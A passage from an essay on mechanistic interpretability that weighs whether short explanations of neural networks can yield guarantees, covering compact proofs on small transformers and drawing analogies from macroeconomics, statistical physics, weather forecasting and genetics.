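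A less obvious example is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which is 0 for Model A and about 1 for Model B. If a million equally likely outputs have a variance of 1, none can be more than 1,000 away from the mean, so the mean and variance together rule out anything worse than −999. But this limit grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, so it would be too large to be useful for even a tiny black-and-white picture with 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions.

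The theorem doesn't strictly apply to circuits, sparse autoencoder features and written descriptions, because they aren't linear projections of a model's outputs either, but they face the same basic difficulty. An explanation supports a conclusion about the worst case only if someone can also bound how far the rest of the network might move the outputs from what the explanation predicts.

A decision maker could also ask questions rather than accept a single explanation. Asking for the model's output on 1,000 chosen inputs would leave 999,000 unchecked. A much better method would be to ask whether any output in the first half of the range is below zero, then repeat the question within whichever half contains the bad input. Twenty such questions would locate Model B's bad input, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. But whoever answers the first question needs a way to check half a million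 inputs at once.

Yang and colleagues suggest recommending the best action instead of explaining the model. This approach has the same problem, because whoever makes the recommendation has to know the worst case. The recommender must also know what the decision maker values, and people often override such recommendations.

Someone who can read the weights may be able to answer questions about many inputs at once. Suppose Model B is this network, where *x* is the number of the input:

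h = max(0, x − 999,999)

output = 1.001 − 1,000·h

The value of h is 0 for every input except the last, where it is 1. Anyone who reads these two lines knows where the model fails and how badly, without running it. The decision maker in *Explaining Models* never sees inside the model. Large networks are harder to read, but researchers have used the same idea to prove things about small ones.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

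In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to test exhaustively. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of them.

Each network has a single attention head. The researchers found that it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give the next number down, then copies whatever it attends to most. If the input is 5, 9, 60 and 62, it gives 62 almost 12 times as much attention as 60, and gives practically none to 5 or 9.

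The researchers then used this explanation to prove that the networks are accurate. A proof here is a calculation that produces a percentage and guarantees that the network's accuracy is at least that high. The length of the proof is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where the explanation didn't cover some part of the network, the researchers had to assume that this part behaved as badly as possible. They compared 102 proof strategies, including these:

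| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three paths and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to check even fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify two of the paths, with careful limits on the error | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Simplify the same two paths, with crude limits on the error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

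The second strategy relies on a proof that if a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. This makes the calculation about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The third strategy makes the calculation another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. The networks are equally accurate in every row, so the lower guarantees come from gaps in the explanation and in the methods for limiting error.

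For proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore regard compact proofs as a way to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The method shows the tradeoff between the two, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

The main obstacle to a useful guarantee was that small errors with no known pattern added up. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each randomly 1 or −1. They mostly cancel, so their total is typically around 10, but a guarantee has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a network's matrices (its tables of weights) separately, their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

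They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up. If they are right, a compact explanation could describe a network well and still guarantee little about it. They suggest accepting estimates of what typically happens instead of worst-case guarantees, as the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work, does with its heuristic explanations.

### Proofs for other networks

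Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations that all look plausible. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine reorderings of five objects, such as a swap followed by a rotation. Two earlier teams had disagreed about how such networks work. Wu and colleagues found structure both teams had missed and combined the two accounts into one. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

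This is good evidence that the new explanation is better, but the guarantee was weaker for more than half of the networks, even though all the networks had learned the same task. The explanation may be incomplete for those networks, or the proof may have given a weaker guarantee than was possible.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examines networks that add numbers as if on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. Earlier researchers had described one part of such a network by running it on every input, which reproduces the part's behavior without giving a shorter description of it. The paper explains this part as doing something like numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin strips. According to Wu and colleagues, this insight made it possible to calculate an upper limit on the network's error, using an amount of computation that grows only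 in proportion to the network's size.

People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it rebuilds the activations of several layers from a single set of features. A proof can follow the error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

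where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 3 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. With current crosscoders, the limits are too loose to guarantee anything about a whole model. In experiments on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, they were informative only within a single layer of neurons.

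Part of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for this overlap. With these crosscoders, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. How many interactions an explanation has to cover therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the features. This is encouraging for people who want to understand networks part by part, although stronger penalties made the reconstruction worse.

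### Guarantees near a chosen input

Some researchers prove guarantees only for inputs similar to one they have chosen. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* analyzes an image classifier and a proposed circuit side by side to prove that their outputs stay close for every picture within a small distance of a given one. Circuits found by testing samples could stop matching the classifier after tiny changes to the picture.

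Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, did something similar for language models. They proved a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the model's real activations, however the words in a given sentence were replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2, the limit for any single activation was less than 1 at an early layer but grew in later layers. Using such limits to retrain one autoencoder reduced its limit by about 90%.

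Even after retraining, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest whichever synonyms were used. They think this is partly because the model itself is sensitive to small changes in wording, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. Their proofs also cover only one layer at a time, not yet a whole model.

A guarantee that holds only near a chosen input doesn't help if the dangerous input is somewhere else, and random testing rarely finds such inputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more efficient search, which shifts effort toward promising partial responses while the model is still writing them. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) suggests training networks to avoid dangerous events by using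 estimates based on the weights, since those events might never occur during ordinary training. Both approaches require someone to specify the dangerous event in advance, so they can't be relied on to catch an edge case nobody has thought of.

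## What macroeconomics shows about explaining a system by its aggregates

An economy is also high-dimensional. Millions of households and firms make decisions that affect one another, and macroeconomists try to explain the result with a few aggregates, which are totals and averages such as output, employment and inflation. Dean Ball likened neural networks to markets because nobody designs either in detail. Economists who use neural networks have also drawn a comparison. The other parallels below come from neither side of the debate about networks and rest only on the reasons given for them.

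### Patterns rather than particulars

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Friedrich Hayek argued that economists had copied the methods of physics without having the same kind of problem. He used the scientist Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganized and organized complexity. To explain a system with unorganized complexity, such as a gas, we only need to know how common each kind of element is. When complexity is organized, the outcome also depends on how the elements are connected, so statistics about them can't replace information about each one. Hayek thought markets had organized complexity. Trained networks do too, since shuffling a network's weights would leave their average and spread unchanged but destroy its abilities.

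Hayek expected only "pattern predictions" for systems of organized complexity, meaning predictions about the general character of what will happen. His example is a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can find all that out, but a spectator who knows the rules can soon tell which game it is and what kinds of moves to expect. Evidence can still refute pattern predictions, because they rule some things out.

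Hayek had set out the idea ten years earlier in *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), where he called this kind of account an explanation of the principle. One of his examples was the theory of evolution by natural selection, which doesn't predict which species will appear but does rule out horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Gao and colleagues similarly predicted from a circuit that a model would fail on long nested lists. They couldn't have predicted everything the model would write, but they knew what kind of mistake to look for.

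Hayek also gives an example about computers in the 1964 essay. An observer learns little from statistics on how a population of computers behaves without also knowing the code they run. His argument is hard to apply to neural networks because researchers do have the equivalent of the code. He thought the main difficulty with a market was finding out the particular facts, because each participant knows things that no observer does. He expected computers to derive predictions easily once those facts were known. Researchers have every weight in a network and can get an exact prediction by running it, yet they still don't understand it.

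Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, separates two problems in Hayek's account of complex systems. The data problem is that we cannot hope to collect enough facts to fill in a theory. The theory problem concerns the theoretical models themselves. A network doesn't have this data problem, so Hayek's work supports Ball less than the similarity between networks and markets suggests.

In the lecture, Hayek also warned against explanations built on whatever is easy to measure. Governments had tried to keep employment high by keeping total spending high, because the two had tended to move together. Hayek thought economists had accepted spending as the cause of employment only because they could measure the correlation. He blamed unemployment on wages and prices that had drawn workers into the wrong industries, but he admitted that nobody could measure the right wages and prices or test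 his account statistically. His preference for "true but imperfect knowledge" over false precision is reasonable, but he left his audience few ways to check which they had. People who defend rough explanations of networks face the same difficulty.

### One number for a whole distribution

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998) contains one of the most successful summaries in macroeconomics. Households in their model economy sometimes lose their jobs and can't fully insure against it, so they save. Some become rich and others stay poor. The whole economy also switches between good times and bad.

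A household deciding how much to save needs to forecast wages and interest rates, which depend on how much capital (such as machines and buildings) households own in total. Next quarter's total depends on how much each household saves now, which depends on its wealth. A perfect forecast could therefore require knowing the entire distribution of wealth, which has as many dimensions as there are households.

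Krusell and Smith supposed that households look only at the mean of the distribution. They then checked whether this was good enough:

1. Guess a rule that predicts next quarter's mean capital from this quarter's, with one version for good times and one for bad.
2. Work out how much a household should save if it believes the rule.
3. Simulate thousands of these households over thousands of quarters.
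4. Fit a new rule to the simulated means, and repeat until the rule stops changing.

In good times, the final rule was

ln K′ = 0.095 + 0.962 ln K

where K is mean capital now and K′ is mean capital next quarter. If K is 11.5, the rule predicts about 11.53. Its R², the share of the variation it accounts for, was 0.999998. Krusell and Smith had been prepared to add more statistics, such as the spread of wealth, but the mean was nearly sufficient. They called this result approximate aggregation.

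Using only mean wealth works because almost all the households respond to extra wealth in the same way. Suppose every household keeps 90% of its wealth and adds 2. Two households with 10 and 30 end up with 11 and 29, for a total of 40. Two households with 20 each also end up with a total of 40, so the mean is enough to predict the new total. But if households keep 80% of their first 20 and everything above that, and add nothing, the unequal pair ends up with a total of 34 and the equal pair with 32, so the mean is no longer enough.

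Preston and Roca (2006) solved the same kind of model by a different method and found that a household's saving was almost a straight-line function of its own capital. The very poorest households depart from the line, but they own so little that they hardly affect the total.

The mean is an approximate version of the coarse-grainings that Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for, because averaging and then simulating gives almost the same answer as simulating and then averaging. So a system with an enormous number of dimensions can still have a one-line account of a chosen quantity, but that account is useless for predicting what will happen to a particular household. It also summarizes an economy that Krusell and Smith invented, with households that differ mainly in their luck, so the finding is closer to a result about a toy network than to one about a commercial language model.

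Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, objects to how economists have built such models since. They usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people make the best forecasts that knowing how the economy works would allow. To forecast prices, people in these models must therefore forecast entire distributions of wealth, which leads to an equation so hard to solve that it is nicknamed the "Monster equation". Moll finds the assumption unrealistic and wants to replace it. In the slides for a July 2025 talk, he wrote that what economists are doing "makes no sense". If he is right, some of the dimensions that make these models hard to solve come from the economists' assumptions rather than from the economy.

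### How a near-perfect fit can mislead

Den Haan (2010), in *Accuracy of models with heterogeneous agents*, showed that a rule can have an extremely high R² and still be badly wrong, so even an R² of 0.999998 is not conclusive. He took a rule fitted to a Krusell-Smith economy, weakened the link between one period's capital and the next, and adjusted the constant to keep the average error at zero. He then calculated how much capital would vary if the altered rule were true.

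| Rule | R² | Implied standard deviation of log capital |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999997 | 0.0248 |
| Slightly altered | 0.9999 | 0.0217 |
| Altered more | 0.999 | 0.0174 |
| Altered most | 0.99 | 0.0113 |

*Assessing the accuracy of the aggregate law of motion* (2010) reports that the true variability of capital can be 14% higher than the rule implies when R² is 0.9999, and 119% higher when R² is 0.99.

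The usual test misses how errors accumulate, because it gives the rule the true value of capital at the start of every period and checks its prediction only one period ahead. Suppose a rule's prediction is 0.1% too high each period and 96% of any error carries over to the next. The usual test would show an error of only 0.1%, but after running on its own for 100 periods the rule would be off by about 2.5%.

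Den Haan therefore starts the rule once, lets it run on its own predictions with the same economy-wide shocks as the full simulation, and measures the largest gap between the two. The Krusell-Smith rule passed this test with a maximum error of 0.114%. In one of the artificial economies he built for comparison, R² never fell below 0.9998, yet the largest error was always at least 1.8%, in a series with a standard deviation of only 2.5%. He also points out that Krusell and Smith had checked forecasts 100 periods ahead as well as R², and he considers that check as powerful as his own test.

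Researchers use something like the weaker test when they replace only one layer of a network with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. They also do so when they study an attribution graph, because its error nodes put back whatever the readable features missed. A stricter test would replace every layer at once and have the replacement model write thousands of tokens, continuing from its own earlier output. A model that fails this test might still help explain single steps, but it would not be reliable for forecasting a long run of them.

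### Consistent people and erratic totals

Krusell and Smith found simple aggregate behavior because the households in their model saved in similar ways. In a series of papers in the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that sensible behavior by every individual generally guarantees very little about aggregate behavior.

Suppose Ana owns 10 loaves of bread and Ben owns 10 pieces of cloth. Ana always wants two loaves for each piece of cloth, and Ben wants two pieces of cloth for each loaf. A piece of cloth costs 1. If a loaf also costs 1, each person has wealth of 10 and can afford 3⅓ of their preferred bundles, which cost 3 each. Ana's bundles contain 6⅔ loaves and Ben's contain 3⅓, so together they want 10 loaves, which is how many there are.

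If the price of bread doubles, Ana's loaves are worth 20 and her bundle costs 5, so she wants 8 loaves. Ben still has 10 to spend and his bundle costs 4, so he wants 2½. Together they want 10½ loaves, more than they did at the lower price. Each of them would buy less bread if its price rose and their wealth stayed the same, but the higher price makes Ana richer, and she prefers bread. Since they now want more bread than exists, its price will tend to rise further instead of returning to 1.

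The general result concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want minus the amount they own. When everyone is rational, total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and satisfies

p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ = 0

where pᵢ is the price of a good and zᵢ is the excess demand for it. The equation says that people can only pay for what they want with what they own. Economists hoped that rationality would imply much more, such as a single set of prices that clears every market. But for any function with those three properties, there is an economy of rational people, no more of them than there are goods, that has exactly that excess demand, at least as long as no price is too close to zero.

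Macroeconomics gives us a reason to doubt that a general principle about a system's parts will explain the whole. The principle that every consumer chooses the best bundle they can afford describes each consumer clearly but leaves total demand almost unrestricted. Knowing that every neuron adds up its inputs and replaces negative results with zero probably helps us as little to understand a language model.

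The theorem is less of a problem for someone who knows the particular parts and how they combine. It is general because it allows any tastes and any division of property. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that rationality has testable consequences for the whole economy when economists observe each person's property or income along with prices. Interpretability researchers know every connection in the network they study, so the theorem doesn't rule out tracing a circuit. But it suggests that a list of features with no account of their interactions could leave most of the network's behavior undetermined.

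### A regularity that breaks when policy relies on it

An aggregate pattern can also stop holding once someone uses it to set policy. Robert Lucas argued this in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), and economists call it the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, because firms and workers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in demand for what they sell:

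unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades, inflation has varied randomly around 2%, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who knows nothing about expectations plots the data and finds a perfect fit:

unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

On this evidence, the government decides to hold inflation at 6% to bring unemployment down to 4%. This works at first. But people soon learn to expect 6% inflation, so it no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to its original 6% while inflation stays higher than before. More data from the earlier decades wouldn't have revealed the problem, because nobody had tried the policy then.

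The same objection applies to Krusell and Smith's rule. Households in their economy save partly because they might lose their jobs. If a government introduced generous unemployment insurance, households would have less reason to save, and someone would have to repeat the four steps to find the new rule. The mean might again be nearly sufficient, but the numbers 0.095 and 0.962 would probably be wrong.

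Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes and the available technology. In interpretability, this gives researchers a reason to prefer an explanation of the mechanism over a correlation between an internal signal and the output, especially if they plan to change the network.

A network with fixed weights can't adapt to the people explaining it the way the public adapts to a government, so a correct explanation stays correct until someone retrains the network. Dubach feared that developers might reward a network for harmless-looking descriptions of its activations. They would then be making the government's mistake of relying on a pattern that their own retraining may break.

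### Whether a few predictors are enough

Economists also disagree about whether real data support short explanations. A researcher can forecast economic growth with hundreds of indicators, as Liberty Street Economics' *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (2018) explains. The researcher can find the few that matter and ignore the others, or keep them all but shrink their estimated effects toward zero to avoid fitting the model to chance patterns.

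In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested whether the data support using few indicators or many. Their model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the indicators. Each weight is zero with probability 1 − *q*, and is otherwise drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. Most methods build in a choice between few indicators and many, but this one estimates both *q* and the width of the bell curve from the data. A low *q* means that only a few indicators affect the prediction, and a narrow curve means that each of those has a small effect.

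The researchers applied the model to six well-known datasets:

| Field | What they predicted |
|---|---|
| Macroeconomics | Economic activity in the United States |
| Macroeconomics | Differences in growth between countries |
| Finance | The extra return on US stocks over safe assets |
| Finance | Differences in returns between US stocks |
| Microeconomics | Changes in crime rates across US states |
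| Microeconomics | Court rulings on government seizures of private property |

In *The Illusion of Sparsity*, only the crime data clearly favored a very low *q*. In the other five cases, including more than a handful of indicators improved the predictions. The data were also much less informative about which indicators to use than about how many, so a short list of "the causes of growth" might be one of many that fit about equally well.

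A method that assumes few indicators matter can easily create the illusion that few do. Suppose 100 unrelated indicators each account for 1% of the changes in a country's growth. The method may report the best five and set the others to zero, even though those five account for only 5% of the changes. In simulations with 100 indicators and 200 observations, Giannone and colleagues found that the lasso, a popular method of this kind, often made this mistake, and that it vastly overstated sparsity when all 100 indicators had real effects. Their own method usually recovered the right degree of sparsity, but it tended to find too few indicators when the indicators together had little predictive power.

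They also found that their model predicted new data better than sparse models in all six applications. This is strong evidence that short lists left out useful information. It is weaker evidence about causes, because a variable can predict an outcome without causing it, and the researchers warn against reading their models as causal explanations. Their method also assumes that the nonzero weights follow a bell curve, although they checked that the results didn't depend entirely on this assumption.

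Sparsity also depends on how a researcher describes the data. If growth depends only on the average of 100 indicators, a model needs all 100 when it uses them individually but only one number when it uses their average. Giannone and colleagues point out that anyone who has looked at the data can construct a combination of indicators that makes a model look sparse, so they tested for sparsity only in the original indicators.

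A network's original variables are its neurons. By the economists' argument, a sparse autoencoder proves little by finding other directions in which the activations look sparse. Autoencoders pass a harder test when the same dictionary works on new text and predicts the effect of removing a feature, as it did for the Arabic feature.

### How well structural and statistical models forecast

The structural models that economists built in response to Lucas derive aggregates from the choices of households and firms, and economists can explain what most of the equations mean. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010), Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that a standard model of this kind forecast US inflation and growth very poorly, but that statistical models and experts' judgment did equally badly. They noted that inflation and growth were unusually steady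 in the period they studied, so there wasn't much to forecast. Their result is therefore only weak evidence for or against the structural model as an explanation.

Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi ran a more damaging test in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022). They fitted the most widely used structural model to mislabeled data, so that the series labeled inflation might really be hours worked. The fit was often only slightly worse, and in a large share of cases it was better, even on data they hadn't used for fitting. They also simulated data from the model and found that centuries' worth was not enough to recover its parameters accurately.

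If a model works about as well with hours worked in place of inflation, its accuracy can't come from a correct theory of inflation. Its parts have readable names, but those names aren't evidence that the model is faithful. Interpretability researchers could run a similar test by shuffling their feature labels and checking whether the explanation predicts the network's behavior any worse.

Large statistical models sometimes forecast best even when a short explanation exists. Fernández-Villaverde (2025), in *Deep Learning in Economics*, generated 300 observations, a typical number for quarterly economic data, from this process:

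yₜ = 0.95yₜ₋₁ + εₜ − 0.90εₜ₋₁

Each ε is a random shock. He then tried to predict y from its own past values. Forecasts usually get worse as a model approaches one coefficient per observation, because it starts to fit noise. Beyond that point, forecasts can improve again (an effect called double descent), because many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly and the fitting method selects one with small values. His best model used 191 past values, which left only 49 complete cases from the 240 training observations to fit 192 coefficients.

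The equation above has only two coefficients, but someone who saw only the winning model might conclude that the process was very complicated. The size of a good predictor is therefore poor evidence of how long the shortest explanation is. The example favors this conclusion, because Fernández-Villaverde chose the coefficients so that the distant past would matter. Even someone who knew the process exactly could predict only about 2.5% of the variance one step ahead. Nobody knows whether an equally short description could explain a large language model's predictions.

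### Neural networks that solve economic models

Economists have also begun to use neural networks to solve their structural models. The equations may fit on a page, but solving them means finding how much every household would save in every possible situation. Prices and households' choices depend on each other, so they must be solved for together. The older approach, calculating an answer at every point on a grid, soon becomes impossible because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables.

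Fernández-Villaverde, Nuño and Perla (2024), in *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality*, propose to have a neural network learn the solution. They divide the problem into two steps:

solution ≈ g(φ(X))

Here X is the full state of the economy, φ rewrites it in more convenient terms, and g calculates the answer from those terms. They illustrate the first step with a formula for output from capital *k* and labor *l*:

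y = kᵅl¹⁻ᵅ

In logarithms, this becomes a simple weighted sum:

ln y = α ln k + (1 − α) ln l

Nothing about production has changed, but the logarithms make the relationship a straight line.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues themselves compare their work with that of Krusell and Smith, whose use of the mean is a version of φ chosen by hand. A neural network can learn such a representation when economists don't know enough to choose one. The researchers say that networks may "tame" the problem of high dimension but not break it, because the problem always returns in the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues' hardness proofs likewise concern the worst case rather than the networks that people actually train.

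A convenient representation can be larger than the original. In another example, Fernández-Villaverde starts with an economy described by two variables, capital and technology. Both keep growing, so the economy never settles into a range that a standard method can handle. He divides capital by the previous period's technology and separately tracks the latest shock and that earlier level of technology. The economy now has three variables, but a standard program can solve it almost perfectly in a fraction of a second. Sparse autoencoders similarly use more variables to get a more convenient representation, since their dictionaries usually have far more features than the layer has activations.

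An economist who solves a model this way understands its assumptions, because people wrote them, but may not understand the solution, which is in a network's weights. The economist can still check the solution against the model's equations. Interpretability researchers usually have no such equations. They have the solution that training found, and they want a short description of the problem it solves.

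### What researchers can do to a network but not to an economy

Macroeconomists have one history to learn from, and 300 quarterly observations take 75 years to collect. Interpretability researchers can produce as many observations as they can pay for. They can also copy a network, change a single activation in the copy, and compare the results. If the government in the inflation example had been able to test its policy on a copy of the economy, it could have discovered its mistake before anyone lost money.

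This difference makes economists' failures weaker evidence that trying to explain networks is futile. Economists are unsure which indicators predict growth partly because they are short of data, a problem interpretability researchers don't have. But better experiments don't always settle which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues could intervene on a tiny network as often as they liked and still couldn't tell which of two algorithms it used.

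Economists have the advantage of knowing what the parts of their system are, because people understood wages, loaves and households before there was a science of economics. They also know what role some aggregates play. In the Krusell-Smith economy, wages and interest rates depend on total capital by assumption, so mean capital was an obvious summary to try. No such assumption makes the average activity of a thousand neurons meaningful. Researchers who study neurons have to find the right variables before they can ask whether a few of them are enough to explain the system, and approximate aggregation doesn't help them find those variables.

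Once developers put an AI system into use, the difference between networks and economies gets smaller, because developers can copy the network but not the people who respond to it. Suppose the spam filter with six weights is accurate because spammers use more exclamation marks than other strangers do. Anyone can verify from the weights that exclamation marks raise the score of a stranger's email. If spammers learn this and stop using them, the explanation will still be correct, but the filter will no longer catch spam.

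## When physics, weather, genetics and neuroscience find simple descriptions

Krusell and Smith could summarize an economy by its average capital because its households saved in similar ways. Scientists in other fields also use a few terms to describe systems with enormous numbers of variables. These descriptions work for different reasons, only some of which could apply to a neural network.

### Why a gas has a temperature

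A liter of air at 0 °C and normal pressure contains about 2.7 × 10²² molecules. Nobody could list their positions and speeds, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough for most of what an engineer wants to know.

These summaries work because of the law of large numbers. Suppose a box holds *N* molecules, each equally likely to be in the left or right half wherever the others are. On average the left half holds *N*/2 of them, with a standard deviation of √*N*/2. As a share of the average, the typical fluctuation is

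(√*N*/2) / (*N*/2) = 1/√*N*

In a box of 100 molecules, the left half holds about 50, give or take 5, which is a variation of 10%. With 2.7 × 10²² molecules, the variation is about 6 parts in a trillion. Pressure is just as steady because it adds up an enormous number of separate collisions.

Even weak dependence between the parts can spoil this. If every pair of *N* quantities has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their average is

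σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

where σ is the standard deviation of each one. The average of a million independent quantities varies by only 0.1% of σ. If ρ is 0.01, it varies by 10% of σ, and adding more quantities hardly helps.

Some neuroscientists have argued that because a gas has a compact description, the brain should have one too, at a level between single cells and behavior. Lillicrap and Kording object that gas atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, while each brain cell may be unique and still affected by events as far back as the animal's birth. They accept that a rough summary might still help predict something as simple as eye movements.

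Their objection is about brain cells, but much of it applies to artificial neurons. Two molecules of the same gas can trade speeds without changing the temperature, but swapping the values of two neurons can change a network's output. In the original spam filter, an email with three exclamation marks from a known sender gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2.5, for a score of 1. Swapping those values would raise the score to 4.6. A neuron in a plain layered network doesn't keep its value from one email to the next, but its weights still depend on its whole training.

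A network with random weights is much more like a gas than a trained network is, because its weights are independent of one another. This helped the Alignment Research Center estimate the average output of such networks without running them. Training removes this advantage by making the weights depend on one another.

### Settings that hardly matter

A system can also have a short description because most of its parameters make no difference to what people measure. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls this parameter-space compression and distinguishes it from state-space compression, in which a few summary variables, such as a gas's temperature, predict what a system will do.

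Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied a particle that hops along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the chances that it stays put or moves one, two or three sites to either side. Consider two possible rules:

- Rule A: move one site left or right, with a chance of ½ each.
- Rule B: stay put with a chance of ¾, or move two sites left or right with a chance of ⅛ each.

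After one step the rules are easy to tell apart, because the particle is never at its starting point under rule A and is there 75% of the time under rule B. After 100 steps, the chance of finding it there is about 8% under both. Both rules have an average movement of zero and a variance of 1 per step, and over many steps almost nothing else about them affects where the particle is likely to be.

Machta and colleagues measured this effect with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how easily someone could detect a small change in the parameters from the observations. A combination of parameters is "stiff" if a small change to it is easy to detect and "sloppy" if it is hard to detect. In the hopping model, all seven combinations are equally stiff after one step. Later, the stiffest are the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their drift, and how fast they spread. This is why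 people can predict how particles diffuse through water without knowing the bond angle of a water molecule.

Machta and colleagues found similar hierarchies in models of magnetism, radioactive decay and cell signaling, and in a neural network. Measuring the sloppiest parameter combinations they plotted would take about 10 billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest.

This is encouraging for explaining a large network without accounting for every weight, but a network from 2013 or earlier is weak evidence about today's language models. Machta and colleagues also found the hierarchy only when they observed their systems coarsely, looking at the hopping model after many steps and the magnet at a fraction of its sites. Someone who needs to know about every rare output of a network needs finer detail than that. For example, when Merullo and colleagues removed directions in a language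 model's weights that hardly affected its average error, the model lost most of the passages it had memorized. A stiff combination might also mix millions of weights and have no meaning a person could recognize.

Networks that start from different random weights, or have different designs, often end up with similar internal representations. *Invariance before structure* attributes this to parameter-space compression. A description of what those networks share could leave out each network's particular weights, but it would still have to describe the shared representations, which could be very large.

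### Weather forecasts and fronts

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from a network's high-level properties, and point out that meteorologists don't follow every molecule. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because air has a temperature and a pressure, but their description of the atmosphere is still very large. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometers, so a grid of squares 10 kilometers wide, with 100 layers of air above each, has about 510 million boxes. Recording five numbers for each box, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and two for the wind, takes about 2.5 billion numbers.

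A physics-based forecast repeatedly updates each box from its neighbors. In a very simplified version, wind changes the temperature like this:

new temperature = old − (wind speed × time step / box width) × (old − temperature upwind)

Suppose a box is at 15 degrees, the box upwind is at 11, and the wind blows at 10 meters per second. With a time step of 500 seconds, the fraction is 10 × 500 / 10,000 = 0.5, so the new temperature is 13 degrees. A ten-day forecast would take 1,728 such steps for every box, and a real model must also include sunlight, clouds, rain and much else.

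This calculation has no variable for a cold front, the leading edge of a mass of cold air. People find fronts by looking for sharp changes in the numbers. A forecaster who sees a front 180 kilometers away, approaching at 36 kilometers an hour, can say that it will arrive in five hours. The approaching front is a good short explanation of why the afternoon will turn cold. Like the prediction for Dennett's glider, the forecast can fail if something else interferes. To find out whether the front will weaken next week, the forecaster goes back to the grid.

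Weather therefore supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that readable high-level concepts can be real and useful in a system too complicated to follow in detail. It gives less support to the idea that such concepts can replace the detail, because forecasters use both.

Some of the best forecasts now come from systems that are even harder to read. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a neural network operationally alongside its physics-based model. The centre reported that the network outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures. The network learned from past weather records, but the physics-based system still helps produce the estimate of the current atmosphere that each forecast starts from.

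People can trust such a network without an explanation because they compare its forecasts with the actual weather every day. Such checking works much less well for an AI system's rare failures, since there may be none to learn from until a serious one happens.

Weather is also easier to calculate than you might expect from its number of variables. The same physical laws hold in every grid box of a weather model, and over a few minutes the weather in a box depends mostly on the boxes around it. A language model likewise applies the same weights at every position in a text. But those weights differ from one connection to the next, and a word can affect another word that comes thousands of words later.

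### A hundred thousand influences on height

Geneticists long expected inherited traits to have fairly few causes. In 1999, a study of siblings with autism concluded that at least 15 places in the genome must be involved, a strikingly high number at the time. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) estimated that more than 100,000 common differences in DNA, called variants, affect human height. The 697 places in the genome with the clearest effects explained only 16% of the variation in height between people. Across all common variants, the median effect was about 0.14 millimeters.

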